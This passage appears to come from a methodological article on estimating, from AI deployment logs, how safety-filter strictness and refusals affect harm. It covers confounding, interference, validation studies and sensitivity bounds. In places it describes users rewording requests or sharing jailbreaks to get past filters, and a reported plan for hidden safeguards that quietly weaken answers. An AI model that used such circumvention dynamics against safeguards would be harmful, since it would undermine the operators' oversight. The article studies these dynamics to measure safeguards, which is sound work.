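The strict setting halves harm in both groups, but in the log it appears to raise harm by two thirds. The error at each setting is

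[P(U = 1 | T = t, X) − P(U = 1 | X)] × [harm rate with malicious intent at t − harm rate without it at t]

where U = 1 means malicious intent. Malicious users account for 3.16% of the strict conversations instead of 2%, so the estimate there is too high by 1.16% × 4.99% = 0.058 percentage points. At the lenient setting they account for only 0.81%, and the estimate is too low by 0.119 points. Debiased machine learning would report that strictness raises harm by 0.067 points, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.081.

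Strictness would appear to cut harm by 85% if 80% of the malicious conversations had run at the lenient setting instead, and to make no difference if about 69% had run at the strict setting. The log doesn't show which of the three cases is true, so the analyst can only calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. A later section explains how to do this.

Adjusting for a partial measure of intent can remove part of the bias. Suppose the operator also logged a flag that identifies three quarters of the malicious conversations at each setting and no benign ones. Adjusting for this flag gives harm rates of 0.190% and 0.125%. The estimated effect now has the right sign, but it is a fall of 34% instead of the true 50%.

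### How much of the confounding an embedding can capture

Analysts hope that an embedding of the prompt will serve as such a measure. Schulte and colleagues state the condition it must meet. If W is the text and Z its embedding, adjusting for Z is valid if

E{ E[Y | T = t, Z] } = E{ E[Y | T = t, W] }

The embedding can discard anything that does not change this average. Schulte and colleagues assume that the condition holds and that the text contains everything needed for adjustment. The second assumption fails when people with different intentions type the same words, and no embedding can fix that.

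When the text contains clues about the confounders, embeddings usually capture some of those clues. *From Text to Treatment Effects* (2024) compared estimators that used text embeddings with others that had either the true confounders or no information about them. The estimators that used embeddings never did worse than those with no information, but they did not perform as well as those with the true confounders.

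Dawoud and El-Shamy measured the remaining bias in a simulation of 2,000 freelancers. Two hidden traits, ability and motivation, influenced who completed a training course. Ability also determined how the freelancers described themselves in their profiles. The true effect of the course was $557 a month.

| Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | +108% |
| Debiased machine learning, structured data only | +55% |
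| The same with text embeddings, boosted trees | +24% |
| The same with text embeddings, standard neural network | +10% |

Dawoud and El-Shamy attribute the trees' bias to their step-shaped predictions, which fit embeddings poorly. But the profiles were based on ability alone, so motivation may explain part of the bias that remained. Optimised networks reduced the bias to −0.9%. An analyst working with a real log doesn't know the true effect, and so can't tell which network's estimate is closest to it.

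Kireyev notes that an embedding of a chat prompt might miss the prompt's style and any markers of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), even though the model reacts to both. The operator can log these features separately, for instance with a detector for known jailbreak templates. Evidence about intent from outside the prompt, such as earlier violations or the result of a later investigation, is even more useful. However, if the investigation depends on the safety setting, its result is no longer a fair measure of what the user intended beforehand.

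### Changes released together

Operators often release a new model, classifier or interface at the same time as a new threshold, and the estimated effect of the threshold then includes the effects of those other changes. For example, harm may fall because the new model refuses more dangerous requests by itself, or rise because the model is more capable and its harmful answers do more damage.

Anthropic's safeguards against requests to help develop frontier language models show how much can change at once. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original design from the model's system card, a long safety document. Users would not see these safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or retrain a small part of its parameters.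 After a backlash, Anthropic announced a visible version the next day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the details. At least three things changed together, and probably a fourth:

- *The model that answers.* A weakened Fable 5 had answered flagged requests. Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would now answer them.
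- *The notice.* Users would see every switch to Opus 4.8.
- *The information for developers.* Software that calls the model would receive a reason for each refusal, which it could use to decide whether to try again.
- *The requests affected.* Anthropic explained that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, whereas visible ones have to withstand probing. The visible version may therefore have covered more requests.

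An analyst who recorded this as one step in strictness would estimate the combined effect of all these changes, and even the sign of that effect is hard to predict. A notice might deter some users, as deletion notices seem to have done on Facebook, but others learn from it that they need to reword the request.

Comparing the two versions is harder still because the visible one could have run for only about two days before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June. When the model returned in July, it also had the new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic estimated that the invisible safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 conversations in a million (Fortune, 2026). If the overall harm rate were 0.1%, chance alone would move the number of harmful conversations per million by about 60 in either direction, enough to hide the effect of preventing 30 harmful answers. The analyst would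 therefore have to study only flagged requests, but the two versions may have flagged different ones.

To separate such changes, the operator should record the model version, classifier version, fallback model and whether the user saw a notice in every row. It should also run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and store both results. If all the components still change on the same day for everyone, these records show that the changes coincided but cannot separate their effects, so the operator has to release the components at different times or to different random groups of users.

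### Why adjusting for the date can remove overlap too

Attacks, new models and changes in the user base happen at particular times, so adding the date to X can remove the confounding they cause. But if the operator runs one global setting at a time, adding the date also removes overlap, because each date has only one setting.

Suppose an operator tightens its filter for everyone at the start of week 7 of a 12-week log. The harm rate had been falling by 0.004 percentage points a week, from 0.120% in week 1 to 0.100% in week 6. It drops to 0.086% in week 7, then continues to fall at the same pace, reaching 0.066% in week 12. The average falls by 0.034 points, from 0.110% in the first six weeks to 0.076% in the last six, but part of that fall comes from the decline that had already begun. Adjusting for the week can't separate the filter's effect from that decline, because there are no different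 settings to compare within a week.

The analyst could assume a trend instead. If the harm rate at the lenient setting would have kept falling at the same pace, the stricter filter lowered it by 0.010 percentage points. If it would have stayed at 0.100% after week 6, the filter lowered it by 0.024 percentage points on average. Both assumptions fit the log perfectly, so the estimate from a flexible outcome model would depend on how the model extrapolates.

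Adjusting for the date can be harmless when the treatment varies within each period. In Kireyev's largest data set, the model's refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date changed the estimated effect of refusal by at most 0.13 percentage points in the three large data sets tested, because the prompts and moderation scores already accounted for most of the drift. The adjustment didn't remove overlap because the same model both refused and answered risky prompts in every month, whereas a global threshold that changes twice a year does not vary within each month.

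### Adjusting for what the setting has already changed

Adjusting for variables that the safety setting affects can create bias where there was none. These variables include the number of turns in a conversation, the user's later messages and a risk score that the system updates after each reply.

Suppose the setting has no effect on harm. Of every 1,000 users, 100 are persistent, and 10 of those end up with a harmful answer. At the lenient setting, everyone sends a second message. At the strict setting, half of the other 900 users give up after a refusal. Among conversations with a second message, the harm rate is 10 in 1,000 (1%) at the lenient setting and 10 in 550 (1.8%) at the strict one. Restricting the analysis to these longer conversations therefore makes the strict setting appear to increase harm.

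The content of later messages poses the same problem. Kireyev used a language model to classify the next message users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or reworded the request and another 20% used jailbreak tactics. After an ordinary answer, only 6.5% used such tactics. If an analyst adjusts for a jailbreak attempt in the second message as a sign of existing intent, the adjustment could hide harm that a stricter filter provokes, because refusals partly cause these attempts.

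To avoid adjusting for covariates that the setting has affected, the analyst can store each covariate with the time the system computed it and use only values from before the setting acted. For returning users, even the first message of a conversation may reflect earlier refusals, so the analyst can use covariates from before their first exposure to the setting.

Earlier safety settings can affect a variable that helps determine later ones. For example, yesterday's strict setting leads to refusals, the refusals raise the account's risk score, and the higher score makes today's setting stricter. If we want to estimate the effect of a permanent change, adjusting for today's score removes part of that effect, but not adjusting for it leaves today's setting confounded. Frauen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI agents, where early decisions influence later observations. Methods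 for treatments that vary over time, such as the longitudinal approach of Díaz and colleagues, model the sequence step by step, so they need the score and the setting at every step.

### Interference between conversations

If one user's setting affects another conversation, even a randomised comparison can mislead.

Suppose a lenient and a strict setting each handle 100,000 conversations. The lenient setting allows 100 harmful conversations, and the strict one prevents 50 of the 100 that would otherwise occur. Of the 50 people it blocks, 20 switch to an account with the lenient setting and succeed there. The log then contains 120 harmful conversations at the lenient setting and 50 at the strict one, so the strict setting appears to reduce harm by 58%. If every account were strict, those 20 people would have no lenient account to switch to, and harm would fall by 50%, from 100 to 50.

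Sharing jailbreaks can also make a strict filter look too effective. When only a tenth of users face the filter, few people have a reason to search for wording that gets past it. Many more would search and publish what they found if everyone faced it, so harm would be higher than the rate in that tenth suggests. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks covers both retries and sharing, since it includes how many attempts a technique needs and how easily other people can obtain it.

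Repeat users can change an estimate substantially. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5-turbo data set, refusal appeared to make users about 8 percentage points *more* likely to continue. But 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model answer again and often produced the content it had just refused. When Kireyev compared similar prompts only across different users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 7.3. Clustering by user had already widened the original interval to include zero.

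Tracing interference requires a log that links retries, accounts that probably belong to the same person, and near-identical prompts from different people. Statistical models can then describe how outcomes spread. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) addresses interference, dependence over time and hidden confounders together, and reports that no earlier framework offered guarantees with all three present. The method requires the analyst to know which units can affect each other, and it assumes that a few unit-specific traits and shared shocks over time account for the hidden confounding.

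In their model, the treatment is binary and cannot be assigned in response to earlier outcomes. An operator that tightens its filter after a rise in harm violates the second condition. Operators also usually don't know who shares prompts with whom, since much of the sharing happens on other websites.

### Requests, users or periods

A simpler response is to choose a unit large enough to contain most of the interference. Suppose the strict filter stops 80% of attempts at a dangerous request and the lenient one stops 40%. Users reword and retry up to three times until they succeed, and each attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose also that when everyone has the same setting for a period, a quarter of the users who would otherwise have failed succeed by using wording that others have shared.

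| Unit and outcome | Lenient setting | Strict setting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: an attempt succeeds | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| User: at least one of three attempts succeeds | 93.6% | 48.8% | 48% |
| Period: a user succeeds, with or without shared wording | 95.2% | 61.6% | 35% |

The request-level figure correctly measures a filter's immediate effect, but it greatly overstates how many people the strict filter stops. Analysis by user includes retries if the operator can link them, and it suits most questions about a threshold. Each user's setting must stay fixed long enough to observe the retries.

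Analysis by period also includes sharing across users, but it leaves very few independent settings. A two-year log in which the global setting changes every week contains only 104 periods, even if it holds millions of conversations. If the settings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bandwidth of 0.05 would leave about ten weeks near any setting. Shared wording can also outlast the period in which someone found it. Confounding by date is most serious in this analysis because attacks and product releases affect whole periods.

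Randomising by organisation or country is often a reasonable compromise. It contains sharing among colleagues or among speakers of the same language, and it provides many more units than randomising by week.

### Assignments that avoid hidden confounding

Some logs already contain safety settings that are unrelated to risk. Many operators test product changes by hashing each user's identifier into an effectively random number and using that number to assign a version. If the hash determined the safety setting, hidden intent and unlogged signals cannot have influenced it. The analyst should still check that the same hash did not decide who received another new feature. If moderators later moved some accounts to other settings, the analyst should compare users by the setting the hash assigned, because the moves may depend on risk. That comparison measures the effect of assignment, which is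 smaller than the effect of the setting itself if many accounts moved.

A staged rollout lets the analyst adjust for the date without losing overlap. Suppose an operator gives a stricter filter to a random 5% of users in the first week, 25% in the second, 50% in the third and everyone in the fourth. Both settings run side by side for the first three weeks, but the fourth week adds no comparison. Adjusting for the date is necessary because conversations under the stricter filter come disproportionately from later weeks. If the operator starts with employees, volunteers or low-risk countries instead of random users, the comparison is confounded.

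When a rule's inputs are all in the log, the remaining problem is usually overlap. A change to the rule can help if nothing else changed at the same time, because the same inputs then lead to different settings before and after. The rule may also use an input that affects harm only through the setting. For example, a filter might skip a slow second check whenever the servers are busy, and at a given time of day, server load might be unrelated to what users intend. The analyst should then leave load out of X, because including it would remove useful variation in the setting. This fails if an attack made the servers busy.

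## What happened when such methods were used on platform logs

Some platforms can measure how much bias hidden confounders cause, because they have both a detailed log and a randomised experiment on the same users. An analyst can set aside the experiment's control group, estimate the effect from the log alone and compare that estimate with the experiment's result. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, made this comparison for 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, and most of the estimates from debiased machine learning were far from the experimental results. In a later comparison, on job training, the estimates were much closer. Kireyev's study of refusals, the closest application to chatbot logs, had no experiment to check its estimates against.

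### 663 advertising experiments on Facebook

The experiments started between November 2019 and March 2020 in the United States. Facebook randomly split each advertiser's audience, typically putting 90% in a test group and 10% in a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad won an auction for a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the share of test users who saw the ad gives the ad's effect on the people who saw it. Most experiments tracked several outcomes, such as viewing a page, adding an item to a basket or buying it, so there were 1,673 effects to recover.

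For the log-based estimates, Gordon and colleagues dropped the control group and compared test users who saw the ad with those who did not. An advertiser running an ordinary campaign would have only this comparison. In the median experiment, 77% of test users saw the ad. They were far from a random selection, because people who spend more time on Facebook see more ads and tend to do more online in general, and the auction favours users who seem likely to respond.

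X contained over 5,000 features per user, including age, activity on Facebook, declared interests and up to a month of earlier visits or purchases on the advertiser's site. It also included Facebook's own prediction of whether the ad would lead that user to act, which helps decide who wins the auction. Neural networks predicted both exposure and outcomes with three-fold cross-fitting, which required fitting about 10,000 models. For comparison, the study also used propensity score matching, which groups users by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compares outcomes within each group.

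The table gives median results as lift, the extra conversions an ad caused as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway.

| | Page views and similar | Adding to basket and similar | Purchases and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Debiased machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Propensity score matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Median gap between debiased machine learning and the experiment (percentage points) | 115 | 103 | 57 |

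In three quarters of the 1,673 comparisons, the debiased estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance could explain. The errors also went in both directions, so subtracting a typical bias from every estimate would not have fixed them. Among page-view outcomes with a true lift of around 127%, a quarter of the debiased estimates were below −27% and another quarter were above 930%.

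Conversions are rare, so a small absolute error in the predicted conversion rate can produce a large error in lift. Suppose that 0.42% of the people who saw an ad bought the product, and 0.40% would have bought it anyway. The true lift is 5%. If the adjustment predicts 0.34% instead of 0.40%, the estimated lift is 24%. The same error of 0.06 percentage points would be more than half of a 0.1% harm rate.

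Debiased machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in roughly four fifths of cases, and made the error larger in the rest. It removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in a fifth to two fifths of cases, depending on the outcome. An advertiser without an experiment could not have told in which cases the adjustment made the error larger.

### Why 5,000 features were not enough

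The estimates were better for campaigns that sought new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also better when few people would have converted without the ad, and when a smaller share of the audience saw it, which left more unexposed users for comparison. Even then, the errors were large. Outcome models that predicted conversions more accurately did not clearly give better estimates of the ad's effect. An operator should therefore not treat accurate harm predictions as evidence that its covariates account for the confounding.

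Gordon and colleagues believe they faced more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". A user sees an ad only if the ad enters and wins an auction and the user then scrolls far enough. Facebook did not keep the information behind each auction. The features describing users' characteristics, activity and interests dated from the Sunday before the campaign began. The median campaign ran for 30 days, and Facebook kept updating its predictions throughout. The neural networks could therefore adjust only for an outdated summary of the information the auctions had used.

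This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by adding the missing data. As support, it cites a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla that recovered an experimental effect using records of individual bids. But that paper used a different method and relied on an ad-buying system that Tunuguntla had built, so it doesn't show that debiased machine learning would have succeeded on Facebook with better logs.

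Better logging would be expensive for Facebook, which probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Logging is often easier for the operator of a safety filter, which can store the index its own rule uses. But an operator that updates account risk scores every hour and logs them once a week would have Facebook's problem on a smaller scale.

### Other comparisons with experiments

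Adjustment worked much better in an earlier Facebook study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which examined how people influence one another when information spreads on the site. The raw comparison overstated this influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographics and other commonly used variables hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed more than 97%, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of a large experiment. The adjustment used propensity scores, without an outcome model. The study covered only one kind of effect, so it shows that a platform log can contain enough information for adjustment to work, but not how often logs do.

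The most favourable later result comes from outside platform logs. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared debiased machine learning with 37 randomised trials of American job-training and employment programmes. They drew comparison groups from the tax records of 327 million adults. The covariates X included five years of earnings, recent industries of employment, family circumstances and neighbourhood. Across the trials, the debiased machine learning estimates of effects on annual earnings had a correlation of 0.93 with the experimental estimates.

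To find the typical bias, they had to separate it from chance, since the trials' estimates are noisy too. The typical difference between the two estimates was $2,333 a year. Both methods used the same participants, so only the comparison groups contributed chance error, typically $1,366 in the trials and $795 in the tax-record predictions. Removing both leaves

√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

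Adding the sampling error expected in a study without a trial brings the total typical error to $2,073, slightly below the trials' $2,126. True effects varied much more between programmes, with a standard deviation of $5,699, so the estimates could be used to tell strong programmes from weak ones. Chetty and colleagues still firmly reject the hypothesis that all 37 estimates were unbiased. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

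The choice of covariates affected the bias most. The typical bias was $10,603 with demographics alone, $3,822 with work history alone, and $1,717 with the full set. Flexible models also helped, since a linear regression on the full set had a typical bias of $2,698. The debiasing step added little, as the outcome model alone had a typical bias of $1,900. The comparison sample was so large that the outcome model had little regularisation bias to correct.

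Chetty and colleagues explain the contrast between the two results the same way the Facebook study does. Past earnings are closely related to who enrols in job training, while the Facebook data lacked the bidding information that determined who saw an ad. The size of the effects probably matters too. A training programme can raise earnings by thousands of dollars a year, whereas the median ad led to about two extra purchases per 10,000 people who saw it. A bias that is tolerable when studying job training could be many times the effect of an ad, and changes in rare harms are closer in size to the ad effects.

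Many adults enrolled after a sudden setback such as losing a job, a confounder that could not be seen even in earlier tax records. The model therefore predicted earnings that were too high in the year of enrolment, but the later estimates were accurate because the setback had faded. An operator that tightens a filter during an attack cannot wait for the disturbance to fade, because the harm it wants to measure occurs during the attack.

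Evidence from development programmes is less encouraging. In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues used 44 randomised trials to estimate how biased observational studies tend to be. After allowing for that bias, they found that even an infinitely large observational study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. For a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points, so the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.95 points, more than nine times the harm rate. These biases may not carry over to chat logs, and Chetty and colleagues point out that the development studies used much smaller data sets than their own. But the calculation illustrates that collecting more conversations does not remove confounding.

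Advertising researchers have also tried to avoid adjusting user logs altogether. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 past experiments at Meta to predict a campaign's effect from its characteristics and results. In the version of April 2026, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar among campaigns not used to train the model. Crediting each sale to the last ad clicked, a common industry practice, explained 19%. Because the experiments have already measured the effects the model learns to predict, it can use information such as clicks, which would be an invalid covariate in an ordinary causal analysis.

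This approach needs many experiments. With 50, the predictions explained only 37% of the variation. Explained variation also fell by 21 percentage points when the model predicted for a year it had not been trained on. An operator is unlikely to have run 50 randomised trials of a filter threshold, and its users and models may change faster than advertising does.

### Refusals in chatbot logs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev used this randomness to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. The study covers 15 models in two public logs, and four of the models appear in two pools of traffic each, giving 19 model-pool combinations. Within each combination, Kireyev kept only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01 and estimated the effect on the conversations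 that the model refused.

The estimator is a yes-or-no version of the one described earlier, without a kernel. Let m̂₀(X) be the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer, ê(X) the predicted chance of a refusal, and p the share of conversations refused. Each conversation contributes

(Y − m̂₀(X)) / p if the model refused, and

−[ê(X) / (1 − ê(X))] × (Y − m̂₀(X)) / p if it answered.

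For the refused cartoon synopsis from the first section, m̂₀ was 0.293 and p was 0.163. The user left, so the conversation contributed −0.293/0.163 = −1.80. In the one conversation where the model answered the same prompt, m̂₀ was 0.371 and ê was 0.497. That user also left, which suggests m̂₀ is too high for such prompts, so this conversation contributed +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations was −0.134, meaning a refusal made users 13.4 percentage points less likely to continue.

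The example also shows how rough the fitted models' estimates can be. The model refused this prompt nine times out of ten, but the estimated chance of refusal was 56% for one copy and 50% for the other. Ten conversations are too few to estimate the true chance precisely, but if it was 90%, the answered conversation should have had a weight, ê/(1 − ê), of 9 instead of about 1.

Thirteen of the 19 combinations were precise enough for the main results. Each had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among those refusals, and a 95% interval no more than 12 points wide before adjusting for repeat users. In seven of the 13, refusals significantly reduced the chance of continuing, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six, including the only model not trained to behave as a chat assistant, showed no clear effect.

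The table shows those seven and two others, in percentage points. The third column compares pairs of conversations with similar prompts and moderation scores, and the last repeats the main analysis with a different AI judge deciding what counts as a refusal.

| Model | Main estimate (95% interval) | Matched pairs | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 | −13.8 |
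| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 | −11.8 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 | −5.4 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −10.6 | −2.0 |
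| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky prompts | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +7.0 | +8.9 |

Six of the seven significant effects remained significant with the second judge's labels, although those intervals did not account for repeat users. The effect for Vicuna-13b is fragile, since it nearly disappears in both of the other columns. The Koala-13b result is uncertain. It fell from −21 to −3 points, but matched pairs give −10.6, so about half of the raw gap might be a real effect of refusals. But the pairs cover only some of the refused conversations, and the effect may differ among the rest.

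The two GPT-4o rows come from the same model version on the same website, but the estimated effect was more than twice as large in general traffic as in the pool selected for risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, and advises operators to measure it regularly on their own logs.

### How much the randomness contributes

Random sampling protects against hidden confounding only when the log contains both outcomes for nearly the same prompt. Vicuna-13b refused 537 conversations, but Kireyev could match only 61 pairs at the required similarity. The main estimate uses all 537, so for most refusals it relies on prediction models to compare prompts that differ. Like any other adjusted comparison, this is valid only if the variables adjusted for, here the embedding and moderation score, capture everything relevant. Kireyev also calculates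 how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result.

In the three largest pools of risky prompts, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from users who got a refusal and pasted the same prompt into a new conversation, which counts as leaving the first one. Retrying probably doesn't explain all of the loss. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo fell from −11.9 to −27.6 points, though the prompts in those pairs were less alike.

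Repeat users affected precision most in the GPT-3.5-turbo pool. Treating its 29,936 conversations as independent gave an interval from +6.0 to +10.3, which would have made the surprising positive effect look certain. Clustering by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55, so the conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones. That is far fewer than the 10,130 users they came from, so a small number of very active users probably had a large influence. The positive estimate probably reflects the retrying users described earlier.

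Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of the pool the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. It answered few prompts comparable to those it refused, so the main estimate of −24.5 points had an interval 23 points wide. Leaving out conversations with a predicted chance of refusal below 10% or above 90% changed the estimate to −18.0. The models with the strictest safeguards may therefore be the hardest to study from logs.

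### From refusals to a harm curve

Kireyev's results show that an analyst can cheaply apply cross-fitting, text embeddings and clustering to chatbot logs. The refusal labels cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. No experiment measured the same effects, so the results don't establish that the estimates are correct. Kireyev prefers an experiment, where possible, for measuring the effect of a policy change on all users.

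The outcome is also a poor guide to harm. A user who responds to a refusal with a jailbreak counts as having continued, just like one who asks a harmless follow-up question. Most messages after a refusal were retries or jailbreak attempts (see the previous section). A refusal that drives away someone seeking dangerous instructions lowers engagement but may prevent harm.

An operator could replace the engagement outcome with a harm label, but the study's source of randomness would not produce a harm curve. A filter that scores prompts normally gives identical prompts the same score, so at a fixed threshold it blocks all of them or none. If the filter scores answers instead, random differences in wording can put one answer to the same prompt above the threshold and another below it, and the analyst could estimate how blocking affects harm in such cases. With either filter, the threshold stays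 the same, so the log lacks the variation in t that a harm curve requires.

The Facebook, job-training and chatbot studies all used yes-or-no treatments, so none of them tests the kernel estimator that Colangelo and Lee developed for continuous ones. The applications to training hours and air pollution described earlier estimated curves but did not compare them with experiments that randomised the dose. The estimator's accuracy is therefore known from theory and simulations but unproven on platform logs.

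None of these studies estimates a harm curve from an AI deployment log. Kireyev reviewed earlier research and found no study that measured even the causal effect of a refusal from such logs. That review concerned refusals and users' reactions, so it could have missed a published harm curve, and companies may have estimated curves without publishing them.

An operator could test the method on its own traffic by copying the Facebook design. It would randomise the threshold for some users, estimate the harm curve from the remaining users' logs and compare the two. In the earlier example of a randomised band, the estimated difference in harm from a million conversations was 0.035 percentage points, with a margin of ±0.013. If the estimate from the ordinary logs had the same margin, the gap between the two estimates would have a margin of about ±0.018 points. The test could then miss a confounding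 bias half the size of the true effect. Reducing the gap's margin to a tenth of the effect would take almost 30 million conversations in each group. Repeating the comparison across several products or countries, as Chetty and colleagues did across training programmes, would show how large the bias typically is without requiring each test to be that precise.

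## How much hidden confounding a result can survive

An analyst can't tell from a log alone whether hidden confounding has distorted a harm curve. Junzhe Zhang (*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, 2026) constructs two systems that produce identical data, although a treatment of zero gives the best average outcome in one and the worst in the other. The analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*, 2025) trace this idea to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. To explain the link away, an unmeasured trait would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible.

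### A limit on the treatment density

For a continuous setting, the *continuous marginal sensitivity model* limits how far a hidden confounder U can change the treatment density:

1/Γ ≤ f(t|x,u) / f(t|x) ≤ Γ

The analyst can estimate the treatment density f(t|x) from the log, but not f(t|x,u), the density among conversations that also share the hidden trait u. If Γ = 1, the trait has no influence on the setting and unconfoundedness holds. If Γ = 2, conversations with the trait may run at settings near t between half and twice as often as others with the same covariates. The model places no limit on how strongly the trait affects harm.

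Jesson, Solal and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, introduced the model under this name. For a rare yes-or-no harm, its consequences follow from Bayes' rule. Among conversations of kind x, let p be the harm rate of those that ran near t, and q the rate if all of them had run there. Then

p = q × f(t | x, Y(t) = 1) / f(t|x)

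The numerator is the density at t among conversations that would end in harm at that setting. These conversations may differ in their hidden traits, but the density at t given any trait is within a factor of Γ of f(t|x), so the average over traits is too. The true rate q therefore lies between p/Γ and Γp. The same limit applies to conversations that would end harmlessly at t, but it does not narrow this range as long as p is below 1/(1 + Γ), which is a third when Γ = 2.

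Averaging over all kinds of conversation gives the same range for the harm curve. If the debiased estimate at t is 0.1%, the true harm rate lies between 0.1% / Γ and 0.1% × Γ, ignoring random error. To include random error, the analyst can divide the lower end of a valid confidence interval by Γ and multiply the upper end by Γ.

### When a fourfold fall disappears

In the first section's invented log, the adjusted harm rate fell from 0.472% at the lenient setting to 0.118% at the strict one. Suppose these were two points on a continuous curve.

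| Γ | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.472% | 0.118% |
| 1.5 | 0.315% to 0.708% | 0.079% to 0.177% |
| 2 | 0.236% to 0.944% | 0.059% to 0.236% |
| 3 | 0.157% to 1.416% | 0.039% to 0.354% |

At Γ = 1.5, the strict setting still reduces harm by at least 44%. At Γ = 2, the ranges for the two settings meet at 0.236%, so the setting may have no effect. The log would show the same fourfold fall if 0.236% of conversations ended in harm at either setting, and those conversations were twice as likely as similar ones to run at the lenient setting and half as likely to run at the strict one.

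If one harm rate is R times the other, confounding can explain the whole difference once Γ² reaches R. That happens at Γ = 3.2 for a tenfold fall, 1.41 for a halving and 1.12 for a 20% fall. Allowing for sampling error lowers these thresholds. In the invented log, the 95% interval for R runs from about 3.45 to 4.63, so Γ = 1.86 is enough to make the data compatible with no effect.

If the log really had only two settings, the fall would survive a somewhat larger Γ, because the probabilities of the two settings must add up to one. For example, five in six high-risk conversations ran at the strict setting, so no hidden trait could double that share. The worst case also assumes that confounding exaggerates the benefit of strictness. If the operator knows that unlogged signals send riskier users to stricter settings, the true fall is probably larger than the estimate.

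In the earlier log, which did not record malicious intent, strictness appeared to raise harm by a factor of 1.66, but the calculation shows that this result survives only up to Γ = 1.29. Malicious users accounted for 2% of all conversations but only 0.81% of lenient ones, so intent changed the density at the lenient setting by a factor of 2.47. With Γ = 2.5, the analyst would have reported a lenient harm rate between 0.04% and 0.25%, a range that includes the true rate of 0.220%.

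### Choosing Γ

The data do not determine Γ. Analysts often benchmark it by treating a measured covariate as hidden. They estimate the treatment density with and without the covariate and compare the two. In the first section's log, one in six conversations ran at the strict setting, but five in six high-risk ones did, so the risk label has a Γ of 5. Leaving the label out changed the estimated harm rates by factors of 3.0 and 4.3, both within that limit. The fourfold fall might not survive a hidden confounder as closely tied to the setting as the risk label.

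Such benchmarks can mislead in both directions:

- *Hidden confounders may be stronger than measured ones.* An operator that logs account type and country learns little from them about how strongly intent influences the setting.
- *Covariates can stand in for each other.* If the log contains both a risk score and a record of past violations, removing either one may hardly change the density, even if the two together largely determine the setting.
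- *Γ ignores the effect on harm.* Under one global threshold, the date determines the setting completely, so no finite Γ is large enough. Yet harm may barely vary by date.
- *A typical conversation may say little about the harmful ones.* In the log with malicious intent, knowing that a user is benign changes the density by only about 1%. The malicious 2% cause most of the harm, and an average or a 90th percentile would miss them.

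Jesson and colleagues suggest another guide, the share of the outcome's unexplained range that the analyst is willing to attribute to confounding. This works badly for rare harm. At Γ = 2, the range for the strict setting is 0.059% to 0.236%, which covers less than 0.2% of the possible range from 0 to 1 but is enough to erase a fourfold effect.

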